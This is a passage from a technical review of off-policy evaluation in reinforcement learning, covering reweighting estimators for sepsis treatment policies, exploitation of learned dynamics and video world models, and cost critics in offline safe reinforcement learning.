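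The reply makes it unlikely that the AI Clinician's score comes mainly from untreated patients, but it doesn't show that the patients who dominate the estimate are typical. If doctors choose an action 5% of the time at a given decision, a large database will contain plenty of examples of it. But two such choices in a row would occur in only about one stay in 400, and three in a row in about one in 8,000.

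Matsson and Johansson later found gaps in coverage when they reproduced the AI Clinician. They summarised the Boston records with ten representative patients. For patients resembling two of them, the policy recommended a moderate amount of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor, a combination their doctors never gave. The policy's estimated value therefore leaves out the effects of that recommendation.

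### Why never treating anyone can score best

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found the no-treatment problem earlier in 2018. They randomly split the 19,275 patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the rest. They used four estimators: plain and weighted versions of both importance sampling and the doubly robust method. They also estimated each policy's value with a model of patients' responses learned from the training data.

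The learned model gave a value of about 70, which they showed to be far too high. With a discount factor of 0.95, an average stay of 13 intervals, and rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, a mortality rate of $m$ gives a value of roughly

$$0.95^{13} \times 100\,(1 - 2m)$$

The actual mortality of 21% gives a value of about 30, which matches the estimate for the doctors. If nobody died, the value would be about 51. To reach 70, the policy would have to save every patient and cut the average stay to about seven intervals.

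The two unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted estimators gave believable numbers but didn't clearly separate good policies from bad ones. Gottesman and colleagues compared the learned policy with the doctors, with random doses and with no treatment. The weighted doubly robust estimate somewhat favoured the learned policy, but it relied on the same kind of optimistic model. With weighted importance sampling, which doesn't use a model, this advantage disappeared and giving no treatment appeared best.

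Only untreated patients match a policy of never treating anyone, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very ill. Suppose a log contains 100 mild cases with 5% mortality and 100 severe cases with 50% mortality, and doctors treat all of the severe cases and none of the mild ones. The no-treatment policy matches the doctors' decisions only in the mild cases, so WIS estimates its mortality as 5%, compared with 27.5% for the doctors.

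Occasional exceptions don't reliably fix this. If doctors leave 1% of the severe cases untreated, the log contains one such patient on average, with a weight of 100. The plain IS estimate is then correct on average. But 37% of logs this size contain no untreated severe case, and in those logs WIS still estimates 5% mortality.

In their reproduction of the AI Clinician, Matsson and Johansson also found that both policies scored higher than the doctors under WIS, and that the no-treatment policy scored especially well. This held for most of the models they used to predict the doctors' choices, so a better model of those choices may not solve the problem.

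As further evidence for the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by plotting mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose. Their learned policy produced a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero, but so did policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

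The curves look alike because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the five dose levels the learned policy could choose from were tiny compared with the largest doses patients received. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given therefore mostly reflected how much of the drug the patient had received, whatever the policy recommended.

### A large gain measured on two patients

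Recent studies still have very small effective sample sizes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026, tests a policy in which a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments and a critic picks among them. The evaluation used 500 held-out patients, with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death. The doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. FQE also favoured the new policy.

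| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate | Effective sample size, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with critic | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Network trained to copy the doctors | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Action the critic rates highest | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The language-model policy's effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. To limit extreme weights, the researchers kept the probability ratio at each step between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. Removing these limits barely changed the estimate, but doing so can't add patients who received the treatments the policy recommended.

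The other rows show how unreliable the doubly robust estimates are. No policy can have a value below −1, but random doses scored −1.498. A network trained to copy the doctors scored −0.481, which would mean that most patients died. The confidence interval for that score ran from −0.819 to 0.896, nearly the whole possible range.

The confidence interval for the language-model policy is much narrower, but it comes from resampling the same 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. It therefore leaves out the uncertainty from training those models, and it can't show how patients would have fared under recommended treatments that their doctors never gave.

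The agreement between the two estimators is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doubly robust method starts from the same FQE predictions. If FQE overestimates the value of a treatment that few doctors used, there are hardly any patients whose outcomes could correct the error. The size of the gain is also a reason for doubt, because if stays kept their average length, a value of 0.881 would mean mortality of about 2%, compared with 15.2% among the test patients.

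*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* also reports a test on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital. The researchers blended each policy with the local doctors' choices to limit the weights. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data were consistent with no improvement. The blending would shrink any real gain, and the test covered only vasopressor doses.

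Sun and Tang found a similar pattern when they compared many sepsis policies. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death earned 0, so we can read the estimates as survival percentages. Policies with small effective sample sizes had WIS estimates close to 100, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose.

Chance explains some of this. Mortality among their patients was 5.9%, so five patients chosen at random have a 74% chance of all surviving, which would give a perfect score. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate therefore tends to favour policies with little evidence behind them. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size for each comparison to prevent this, but they chose the cutoffs by hand because no standard exists.

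### What agreement with old records can support

Small changes to current practice are the easiest to evaluate this way because many patients have already received similar treatment. Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors already use and policies close to doctors' current practice, and checking the weights before trusting an estimate. They suggest using the results to find changes worth exploring further.

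Even then, the estimated improvement may be too small to distinguish from zero. One of Sun and Tang's policies, which chose a treatment every four hours, had an effective sample size of 162. Its estimated survival was 94.9% (interval 92.5% to 96.7%), compared with 94.1% for the doctors.

Reweighting can also shorten a list of candidate policies, as it did in Tang and Wiens's 2021 sepsis simulation. Unlike in a real hospital, the simulated doctors acted with known probabilities and there were no hidden causes.

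Both Komorowski and colleagues and the researchers behind the language-model policy say that their systems need prospective testing, on new patients, before clinical use. In such a test, doctors would probably see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, stresses that a model can help patients only if doctors act on its advice. It leaves open whether doctors do better with the model than without it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) also study how such advice affects doctors, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The off-policy estimates above don't measure this effect, because they assume that the policy itself chooses every dose.

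In a 2023 paper, Tang and Wiens propose an intermediate step in which clinicians look at a logged case and estimate what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't receive. Simply adding these estimates to the log as extra patients would distort the mix of cases. In their example, two types of patient are equally common, and the reward is always 1 for one type and 0 for the other, whatever the treatment. Adding one estimate for the type with reward 1 raises the estimated average reward from 1/2 to 2/3.

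Their method instead divides each patient's weight between the real outcome and the clinicians' answers, so the mix of patients stays the same. It gave better estimates than importance sampling alone in simple test problems and a simulator, even when some of the answers were wrong or missing. The answers were also simulated, so the experiments don't measure how accurately clinicians can predict the outcome of a treatment they didn't give.

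## Scoring a policy inside a learned model of its environment

Reweighting has almost no usable data when no logged episode resembles what the new policy would do. A learned dynamics model can simulate an episode for any policy, including one that takes actions that aren't in the log, but the result for those actions depends on how the model extrapolates.

### Fitting the model and simulating episodes

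Fitting a dynamics model is ordinary supervised learning, because the log records the state and reward that followed each action. According to Jackson and colleagues, such models typically predict the change in the state rather than the new state, which keeps consecutive predictions close together.

An evaluator can then score a frozen policy as follows:

1. Take a starting state from the log.
2. Compute the policy's action in that state.
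3. Use the model to predict the reward and the next state. If the environment is random, draw the next state from the predicted probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the predicted state until the episode ends, then add up the rewards.
5. Average the returns of many simulated episodes.

One model can score any number of policies, whereas FQE has to fit a new critic for each. The model's one-step predictions are also easier to check than Q-values, because a team can compare the predicted next states with the recorded ones in held-out episodes. But this check covers only single steps, and only the actions the behaviour policy took.

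### How one-step errors compound

From the second step onwards, the model's input is its own earlier prediction. Suppose it overestimates every one-metre move by 2 centimetres. After 50 moves, the simulated robot is a metre too far ahead. Errors grow faster in unstable systems, where a small deviation leads to a larger one. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, the error after 50 steps is

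$$0.02 \times \frac{1.1^{50} - 1}{0.1} \approx 23 \text{ metres}$$

The one-step error on held-out data is 2 centimetres in both cases, so it can't show which of these will happen.

The accumulated error may also carry the simulated robot into states that the log doesn't cover, where the one-step predictions are probably worse. How much this affects the score depends on the rewards. An error of one metre may not matter in the middle of an empty courtyard, but at a doorway it determines whether the robot gets through.

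### Training in the model and testing in it

A simulated return is least trustworthy for a policy that trained inside the same model. Suppose the courtyard has 1,000 possible shortcuts, all blocked in reality, and the model wrongly predicts that ten are open. A policy that trained elsewhere and takes one shortcut at random has a 1% chance of picking one of those ten. A policy that trained in the model has tried many shortcuts and kept whatever raised its simulated return, so it will very likely take one of the ten. Scoring it in the same model then gives it credit for a shortcut that is blocked in reality.

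Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles a critic's maximisation bias, except that the errors are in the predicted states and rewards. It may explain how a learned model of sepsis patients could give a policy a higher value than the policy would earn by saving every patient.

Testing an independent policy in the model avoids this selection, so the errors are about as likely to lower its score as to raise it. The errors can still be large if the policy goes where the log has no data. The same selection happens if a team scores hundreds of independent policies and deploys the one with the highest simulated return.

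A team that trains a policy in one model can score it in a second model fitted to a held-out part of the log. As with FQE, this reduces errors from chance events, but it doesn't help much with actions that nobody tried.

### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a precise definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's real value and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

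$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The definition depends only on how policies are ranked. A model that predicts half of every policy's true value is inaccurate but not exploitable, because the best policy in the model is also the best in reality.

The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. On such a set, a model either ranks all the policies exactly in their true order or reverses at least one pair, unless all the policies have the same value in reality or in the model.

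The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the real value and lowers the simulated one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. It is harder to show that the rankings agree everywhere if no such change exists. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. For functions of this kind, agreement in a small region extends to the whole set.

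The result holds even for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, so it isn't limited to bad policies. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is. It could involve two policies with values of 50 and 50.001, which would make no practical difference. The theorem also doesn't apply to a shortlist of thirty finished policies, because a finite list doesn't contain all the slight variations. The paper includes an example of three policies whose order is the same under every possible transition model, but it gives no general condition that guarantees a safe ranking for finite lists and leaves this as an open question.

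### The safe horizon

A team may accept small reversals, so the paper introduces a tolerance $e$. It counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than $e$ in the real environment while the other is better by more than $e$ in the model. Whether such a reversal can happen depends on the model's accuracy and on how far ahead the rewards matter.

The paper measures inaccuracy by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each next state. Let $d$ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a reversal larger than $e$ is impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

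$$H = \frac{(1+e) + \sqrt{(1-e)^2 + 4e/d}}{2}$$

With $e = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, the square root is $\sqrt{0 + 400} = 20$, so $H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11$. So a model whose predictions are never off by more than one percentage point in this sense is safe up to a discount factor of about 0.909.

The paper constructs a case that reaches the limit, which shows that the limit can't be improved. In a version of that case, a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it breaks. In reality, the gentle setting never breaks the machine, and the rough setting breaks it with a probability of 1% at each step. The learned model swaps these two probabilities.

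| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Real value of always gentle | Real value of always rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.17 |
| 0.909 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.25 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.99 |

The model swaps the last two columns. At a horizon of 11 the reversal is exactly 1, the tolerance in the example. At a horizon of 100, the model gives the higher score to a policy whose true value is about half the other's, although none of the model's probabilities is off by more than 0.01. To keep the reversal within 1 at that horizon, $d$ would have to be about 0.0001.

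A team usually can't apply the formula to its own model, because $d$ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the log. If the prediction for just one untried action might be completely wrong, $d$ could be 1. The formula then gives $H = 1 + e$, or 2 in the example, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.5.

The result also covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot whose position varies continuously. Total variation would be a harsh measure there because it treats any two distinct positions as completely different, whether they are a millimetre or a metre apart.

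A model can still rank policies correctly beyond the safe horizon, because the bound describes the worst case. In an ordinary model, many errors affect all the policies alike or cancel out. The formula is more useful as a guide to how much accuracy a longer horizon requires. For small $d$, a horizon ten times longer requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

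MOPO and MOReL, two offline methods from 2020, try to keep training away from regions where the learned model is likely to be wrong. Both train an ensemble of dynamics models on the logged data and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward. In the version that Jackson and colleagues implemented, the policy trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) - \eta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

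where $\bar r$ is the average of the predicted rewards, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted changes in state, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two of four models predict that a fast move takes the robot 1 metre, and the other two predict 3 metres. The standard deviation is 1. If the average predicted reward is 4 and $\eta$ is 2, the policy receives a reward of 2. Where the four models agree, it would receive the full 4.

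MOReL changes the simulated environment instead. When a prediction is too uncertain, the simulated episode moves to an absorbing state, which has a low reward and which the policy can't leave. A policy that triggers this halfway through an episode therefore loses all the reward it would have earned in the second half. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that MOReL has strong guarantees about how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

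Both methods fail when the ensemble's members share an error, which can also happen with ensembles of critics. If all four models predict that a blocked shortcut is open, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect.

Including a penalty such as MOPO's in the simulated return also mixes the policy's expected performance with how unfamiliar its actions are. As with conservative Q-learning, a cautious policy could therefore score higher than a bolder one that is actually better. To estimate a policy's value, an evaluator should compute the return without the penalty and report the uncertainty separately.

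### Results outside locomotion, and a borrowed rule

Jackson and colleagues compared ten offline algorithms on nine datasets while varying how many real episodes each could use for tuning. Three of the algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, trained policies in learned models. COMBO also adds a pessimistic critic similar to that of conservative Q-learning.

Three of the datasets came from simulated walking and running robots. The other six involved a robotic hand manipulating a pen, kitchen tasks, and mazes. On those six, no model-based method ranked higher than sixth of ten at any tuning budget, and none beat plain imitation of the logged actions. Jackson and colleagues point out that the papers introducing these methods had tested them only on locomotion.

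The dynamics models may not be the main cause. Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics model but trained the policy with a newer algorithm, and the combination beat the existing model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. The comparison also measured the policies' performance in the real environment, not how accurately the models predicted their returns. But it shows that success inside a learned model of a walking robot is little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

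Published results for model-based methods can also look better than a team should expect because some methods use the real environment's rule for ending an episode. The model would normally have to learn from the log when episodes end, but Jackson and colleagues report that earlier model-based methods copied the termination rule from the environment's code. Jackson and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, though they call this access unrealistic and encourage others to avoid it.

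The rule can greatly change the predicted return. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, and an episode ends when it falls. If the robot falls after 100 steps, the policy's return is 100. A model that didn't learn that falling ends the episode might keep adding rewards and predict a return close to 1,000. With the borrowed rule, the simulation stops as soon as the predicted state counts as a fall. A hospital has no such code to copy, so its model would have to learn from the records when and how a patient's stay ends.

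### Video models as test environments for robots

Robotics particularly needs simulated tests because real ones occupy both a robot and a person. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. Hand-built simulators take fewer resources to run, but they take a lot of work to create and often misrepresent contact between objects.

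In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) proposed testing robot policies inside a video model, a method since renamed WorldGym. They argue that robots may have many tasks and policies but share one physical world, so a single model can learn from all the available recordings. Their model takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions and generates the images that would follow. The policy then chooses its next actions from the generated images, and the two alternate for hundreds of steps. Finally, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, judges from frames of the finished video whether the robot completed the task.

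They compared OpenVLA's estimated success rates with its actual success rates in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. The learned model's training data included recordings of OpenVLA in LIBERO. They also tested versions of the policy with random noise added to its actions, which made its behaviour differ from those recordings.

| Policy | Tasks | Actual success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
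| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1 | All four groups | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | All four groups | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | All four groups | 0% | 12% |

The model underestimated the familiar policy on every group of tasks and overestimated all three noisy versions. As Quevedo and colleagues emphasise, the model still preserved the rankings within each part of the table, but the first part ranks four groups of tasks for a single policy, and the second ranks three policies that almost always fail.

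The estimates no longer rank the policies correctly when the two parts are combined. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA without noise succeeds 67% of the time, but the model's estimate is 42%. With the smallest amount of added noise, it succeeds 9% of the time, but the estimate is 50%. A team choosing by these estimates would pick the worse policy. The second estimate has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the order could be due to chance, but even equal estimates would miss a real difference of 58 points.

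The judge, GPT-4o, made too few mistakes on videos from LIBERO itself to explain this pattern. It recognised about 95% of the successful attempts, which would lower a success rate of 91% to 86%, not to 69%, and it rarely mistook a failure for a success. Most of the error therefore probably comes from the generated videos, or from the judge being less reliable on them. Quevedo and colleagues found that the model reproduced the robot arm's movements well but had trouble with objects, which sometimes changed or vanished.

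### Invented successes and drifting scenes

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model trained on them gets few examples of an object staying on the table after a gripper misses it. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result. In the predicted video, the object rises with the gripper even though the gripper closed on nothing.

To measure how often generated videos contain physical errors, one study altered recorded actions to create 160 test cases and had three people review the resulting videos. Before any corrective training, 48% of the videos from the study's own model showed an implausible interaction between robot and object, even though the robot's movements followed the commands closely, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Checking only the robot's movements would have missed these errors.

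To fix this without new recordings of failures, Li and colleagues collected human judgements of errors in about 45,000 generated videos and trained a second model to detect such errors. They then used reinforcement learning to train the video model to make fewer errors when given altered actions. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell to 6%, and the robot's movements remained as accurate as before. They also mention PlayWorld, another 2026 project, which instead broadens the data by training on a robot's autonomous interactions with objects.

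Li and colleagues then tested whether the improved model estimated success rates more accurately. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting, with ten episodes for each of the 24 combinations. People judged the generated videos, and a conventional simulator provided the actual outcomes. The estimated success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points with a baseline model and 7.1 with the improved one.

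The baseline's errors mostly favoured weak policies. A straight line fitted to its results puts the estimated success rate at 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds, but only 91.4% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. By predicting successes that don't happen, the baseline narrows the estimated gap between good and bad policies. The improved model's fitted line is close to the ideal one. But ten episodes per combination is a small sample, and a conventional simulator can't show how well the model predicts a real robot's successes.

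Errors also compound over long episodes. Ma and colleagues ran several video models for 40 seconds, feeding each generated segment back in as the starting point for the next. Several models produced believable footage at first but later failed to keep the camera's viewpoint or the objects' identities consistent. Giving a model a memory that included the first image of the episode substantially reduced this deterioration.

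Ma and colleagues also examined which automatic measures of video quality predict a useful evaluator. People rated generated episodes on a four-level scale, mainly by whether the outcome matched that of the real robot. The frame-to-frame consistency of the robot and objects had a correlation of 0.88 with these ratings. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45, partly because a completely still video has a perfectly consistent background but shows none of the effects of the policy's actions.

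To reduce the human work, they trained a vision-language model to give the ratings. It matched the human rating exactly for 88% of more than 5,000 videos and was within one level for 99%. However, the boundary between correct and incorrect outcomes lies between the middle two levels, so a disagreement of one level can turn a predicted success into a predicted failure.

### What a correlation of 0.983 leaves open

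The strongest result comes from Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They also trained their video model on altered actions and a large collection of videos of people handling objects. They then took six general-purpose policies from RoboArena, which tests such policies on real robots in many laboratories. Each policy had attempted the same 90 sessions. For every attempt, the model generated a video from the first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged whether the robot had succeeded.

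The estimated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The estimates also ranked the policies correctly, except that they tied two policies whose real results differed by a single success.

This test was easier than evaluating a new policy. The model received the whole sequence of actions each policy had taken on the robot, and no such sequence exists for a policy that has never run on it. With the actions already fixed, the policy never had to react to a generated image, so a small error in an image couldn't change what it did next. The actions may also contain clues about the outcome, such as repeated attempts to grasp something.

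Tu and colleagues tested a more demanding use of their video model in simulation, which was to help choose a policy's actions. At each decision, the policy proposed four short action sequences, the video model predicted the outcome of each, and a separate model chose the most promising. The success rate over 90 tasks rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, the equivalent of two extra tasks. Distinguishing good actions from slightly worse ones in the same situation appears much harder than distinguishing strong policies from weak ones.

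Six policies are also a small sample, and Tu and colleagues give no confidence interval for the correlation. If the policies were a random sample from a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.998. Correlations also vary with the design of the video model. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how their model compresses images so that the compressed version of the next image would be easier to predict. This raised the correlation with real-world evaluations by up to 0.45. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the standard design's correlation was at most 0.55 in that comparison.

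A world model's estimates can be heavily biased even if they rank policies perfectly and correlate perfectly with their true success rates. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the model estimates 55%, 65% and 75%, the correlation is exactly 1 because the estimates rise linearly with the true rates, but the estimates are 15 to 35 points too high.

The average error in the study by Tu and colleagues was small, about two sessions out of 90, which rules out a bias of this size for their six policies. But that is a net count, so ten false successes and ten missed ones would cancel out. It also applies only to those sessions. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, a real success rate measured over 90 sessions has a margin of error of about 10 points.

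The bias may be different for a seventh policy than for the first six. In the tests by Quevedo and colleagues, the bias changed from negative to positive when the policy's actions became unfamiliar, and a new policy is likely to differ from those in the training data. The risk is greater if a team trains the policy in the world model or picks it from hundreds by its simulated success rate, because both methods favour policies whose simulated successes would not happen in reality. To measure the bias for a new policy, a team must run real trials of it, which it can then combine with a larger number of simulated trials.

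## Why learned cost estimates miss constraint violations

Checking a cost limit takes an accurate estimate of cost, not just a correct ranking of policies. In symbols, the constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected cost return and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. Many methods estimate $J_c$ with a cost critic, $Q_c(s,a)$, which they train like an ordinary critic but on the logged costs instead of the rewards.

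### How a cost critic steers training

A common approach turns the limit into a price. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, sets how much reward the policy must earn to justify one unit of cost. Training then maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big)$$

and adjusts the price as it goes:

1. Fit a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic $Q_c$ to the log for the current policy.
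2. Average the cost critic's output over starting states and the policy's actions to get an estimated cost return, $\hat J_c$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - \kappa)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with a high $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$.
5. Repeat from step 1.

Suppose the limit is 10, the cost critic predicts a cost return of 8, and the policy's true cost return is 14. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, step 3 lowers the multiplier to 1 + 0.1 × (8 − 10) = 0.8. Using the true cost return, step 3 would have raised it to 1 + 0.1 × (14 − 10) = 1.4.

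That difference can change what the policy does. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with a predicted return of 12 and a predicted cost of 6, or a slow route, with a predicted return of 8 and a predicted cost of 2. Each route's score is its return minus $\lambda$ times its cost. At $\lambda = 1$, both routes score 6. At 0.8, the fast route scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and at 1.4, the slow route does, 5.2 to 3.6. If the cost estimate stays at 8, the multiplier reaches zero after five updates, and the policy then trains as if there were no cost limit.

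When the cost limit restricts the policy, training adjusts the policy until its estimated cost equals the limit. If the limit is 10 and the critic's estimates are always 6 too low, the finished policy has a real cost of 16. Training with an accurate critic would also end with an estimate of 10, so the critic's prediction that such a policy meets the limit is very weak evidence that it does.

The procedure can also fail to settle, because the critics, the policy and the multiplier keep changing in response to each other. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that Lagrangian methods may oscillate, diverge or end up with policies that earn almost no reward. They add that estimating the cost from the log in every round can compound earlier errors.

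### Why the dangerous errors are underestimates

If a critic's cost estimates are always 6 too high and the limit is 10, training would settle at a real cost of 4. The policy would stay within the limit but give up reward it could have earned. However, several features of offline training tend to make the critic underestimate cost.

One reason is the reversed maximisation bias described earlier, which leads the policy to favour actions whose costs the critic underestimates. This bias grows with $\lambda$, so penalising cost more heavily also makes the cost estimate more optimistic.

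A log can also miss violations because they are rare. Suppose a collision costs 100 and happens in 1% of fast passes through a doorway, so the expected cost of a pass is 1. A log with 50 fast passes has a 61% chance of containing no collision, and a critic fitted to such a log would estimate the cost at 0. A log with one collision would give an estimate of 2. The estimate is correct on average over many logs, but too low in most of them.

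Guo and colleagues point out that errors in the reward critic do no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic that ranks them correctly can still mislead training, because step 3 compares the estimated cost itself with the limit.

### Remedies that raise the estimate

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ, 2022) assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones. As Chemingui and colleagues describe it, CPQ also updates its reward critic only with safe transitions, so that high rewards can't draw the policy towards unsafe ones. The method works only if it can recognise unfamiliar actions. It offers little protection against a familiar but risky action that happened to turn out well in the log, such as the fast passes without a collision.

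COptiDICE, also from 2022, estimates how much more or less often each logged state and action would occur under the desired policy than in the log, and weights the logged costs by that ratio. If the policy would take a costly action five times as often as it appears in the log, its cost counts five times. To be cautious, COptiDICE keeps an upper bound on the weighted cost below the limit, rather than the weighted cost itself, in case the log happens to contain few costly outcomes. The bound can't account for states and actions missing from the log, and errors in the weights carry over into it.

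Guo and colleagues instead train an ensemble of cost critics and add a margin for their disagreement:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar Q_c(s,a) + k\,\sigma_c(s,a)$$

Here $\bar Q_c$ is the average of the critics' predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets the size of the margin. Suppose five critics predict 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for the policy whose real cost is 14. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The estimate is then 9.4 with $k = 1$, which is within a limit of 10, and 10.8 with $k = 2$, which exceeds it.

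Guo and colleagues call this an upper confidence bound, but it has no stated probability of holding. It is a true upper bound only if $k$ times the critics' disagreement is at least as large as the error they share. In this example, $k$ would have to be above 4.

On four simulated robots with a cost limit of 10, the method's average costs were between 0% and 89% of the limit, while a Lagrangian version of BCQ reached 64 times the limit on one robot. The low costs can't be attributed to the ensemble alone, because the method also raises the cost critic's predictions during training and keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour.

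They also prove that staying close to the log limits the policy's cost. If $D$ is the largest divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy in any state, the policy's discounted cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

$$\frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\epsilon)\sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step. The term $\epsilon$ is zero or more unless the logged actions are cheaper than the policy's own in every state. With $c_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0$ and a small divergence of 0.01, this comes to about 1,400. No policy can have a discounted cost above 100 in that setting, so the guarantee has no practical force there.

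Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately overestimate costs in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*. They train a generative model on the logged data and use it to produce state-action pairs that either resemble those leading up to a violation or differ from anything in the data. Training then pushes the cost critic's average prediction for these pairs above a chosen threshold and the reward critic's average below another.

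The method labels a step as leading up to a violation if the logged episode incurs a cost within the next few steps. The theory assumes that once a violation becomes unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee of overestimation also requires a penalty weight that depends on the true costs, which are unknown offline.

In their tests on two of the tasks, how far ahead to look had a large effect. The costs in the table are multiples of the limit, so a value above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit on average. The rewards are scaled using the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task.

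| Steps ahead | Navigation task: cost | Navigation task: reward | Four-legged robot: cost | Four-legged robot: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.97 | 2.66 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Looking 14 steps ahead gives a good balance on both tasks, but Tao and colleagues could see this only because they ran the policies. A team with only a log would have to guess how far to look ahead, and could end up with a policy that breaks the limit or achieves nothing.

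Across nine tasks, the policies incurred costs averaging 8% of the limit and kept most of the reward. But the critic used to produce them is unreliable for evaluation, because training forces it to predict high costs for unfamiliar actions whether or not they are harmful. Its output therefore no longer estimates the cost the policy would incur.

### How often policies exceed the limit in real episodes

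*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced DSRL, the benchmark that most of these methods use. It has 38 simulated tasks, 29 on robot movement and navigation and nine on driving. Its logs contain more than 75,000 episodes from policies trained with many different cost limits. They therefore include plenty of both safe and unsafe behaviour, which makes them unusually informative about costs.

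The researchers trained each algorithm on each task with three cost limits and three random seeds, then ran each of the nine resulting policies for 20 episodes. The limits were 20, 40 and 80 on the SafetyGym tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on the others. The researchers divided each policy's average cost by its limit to get a normalised cost, then averaged the nine normalised costs. An algorithm counts as safe on a task if this average is no higher than 1.

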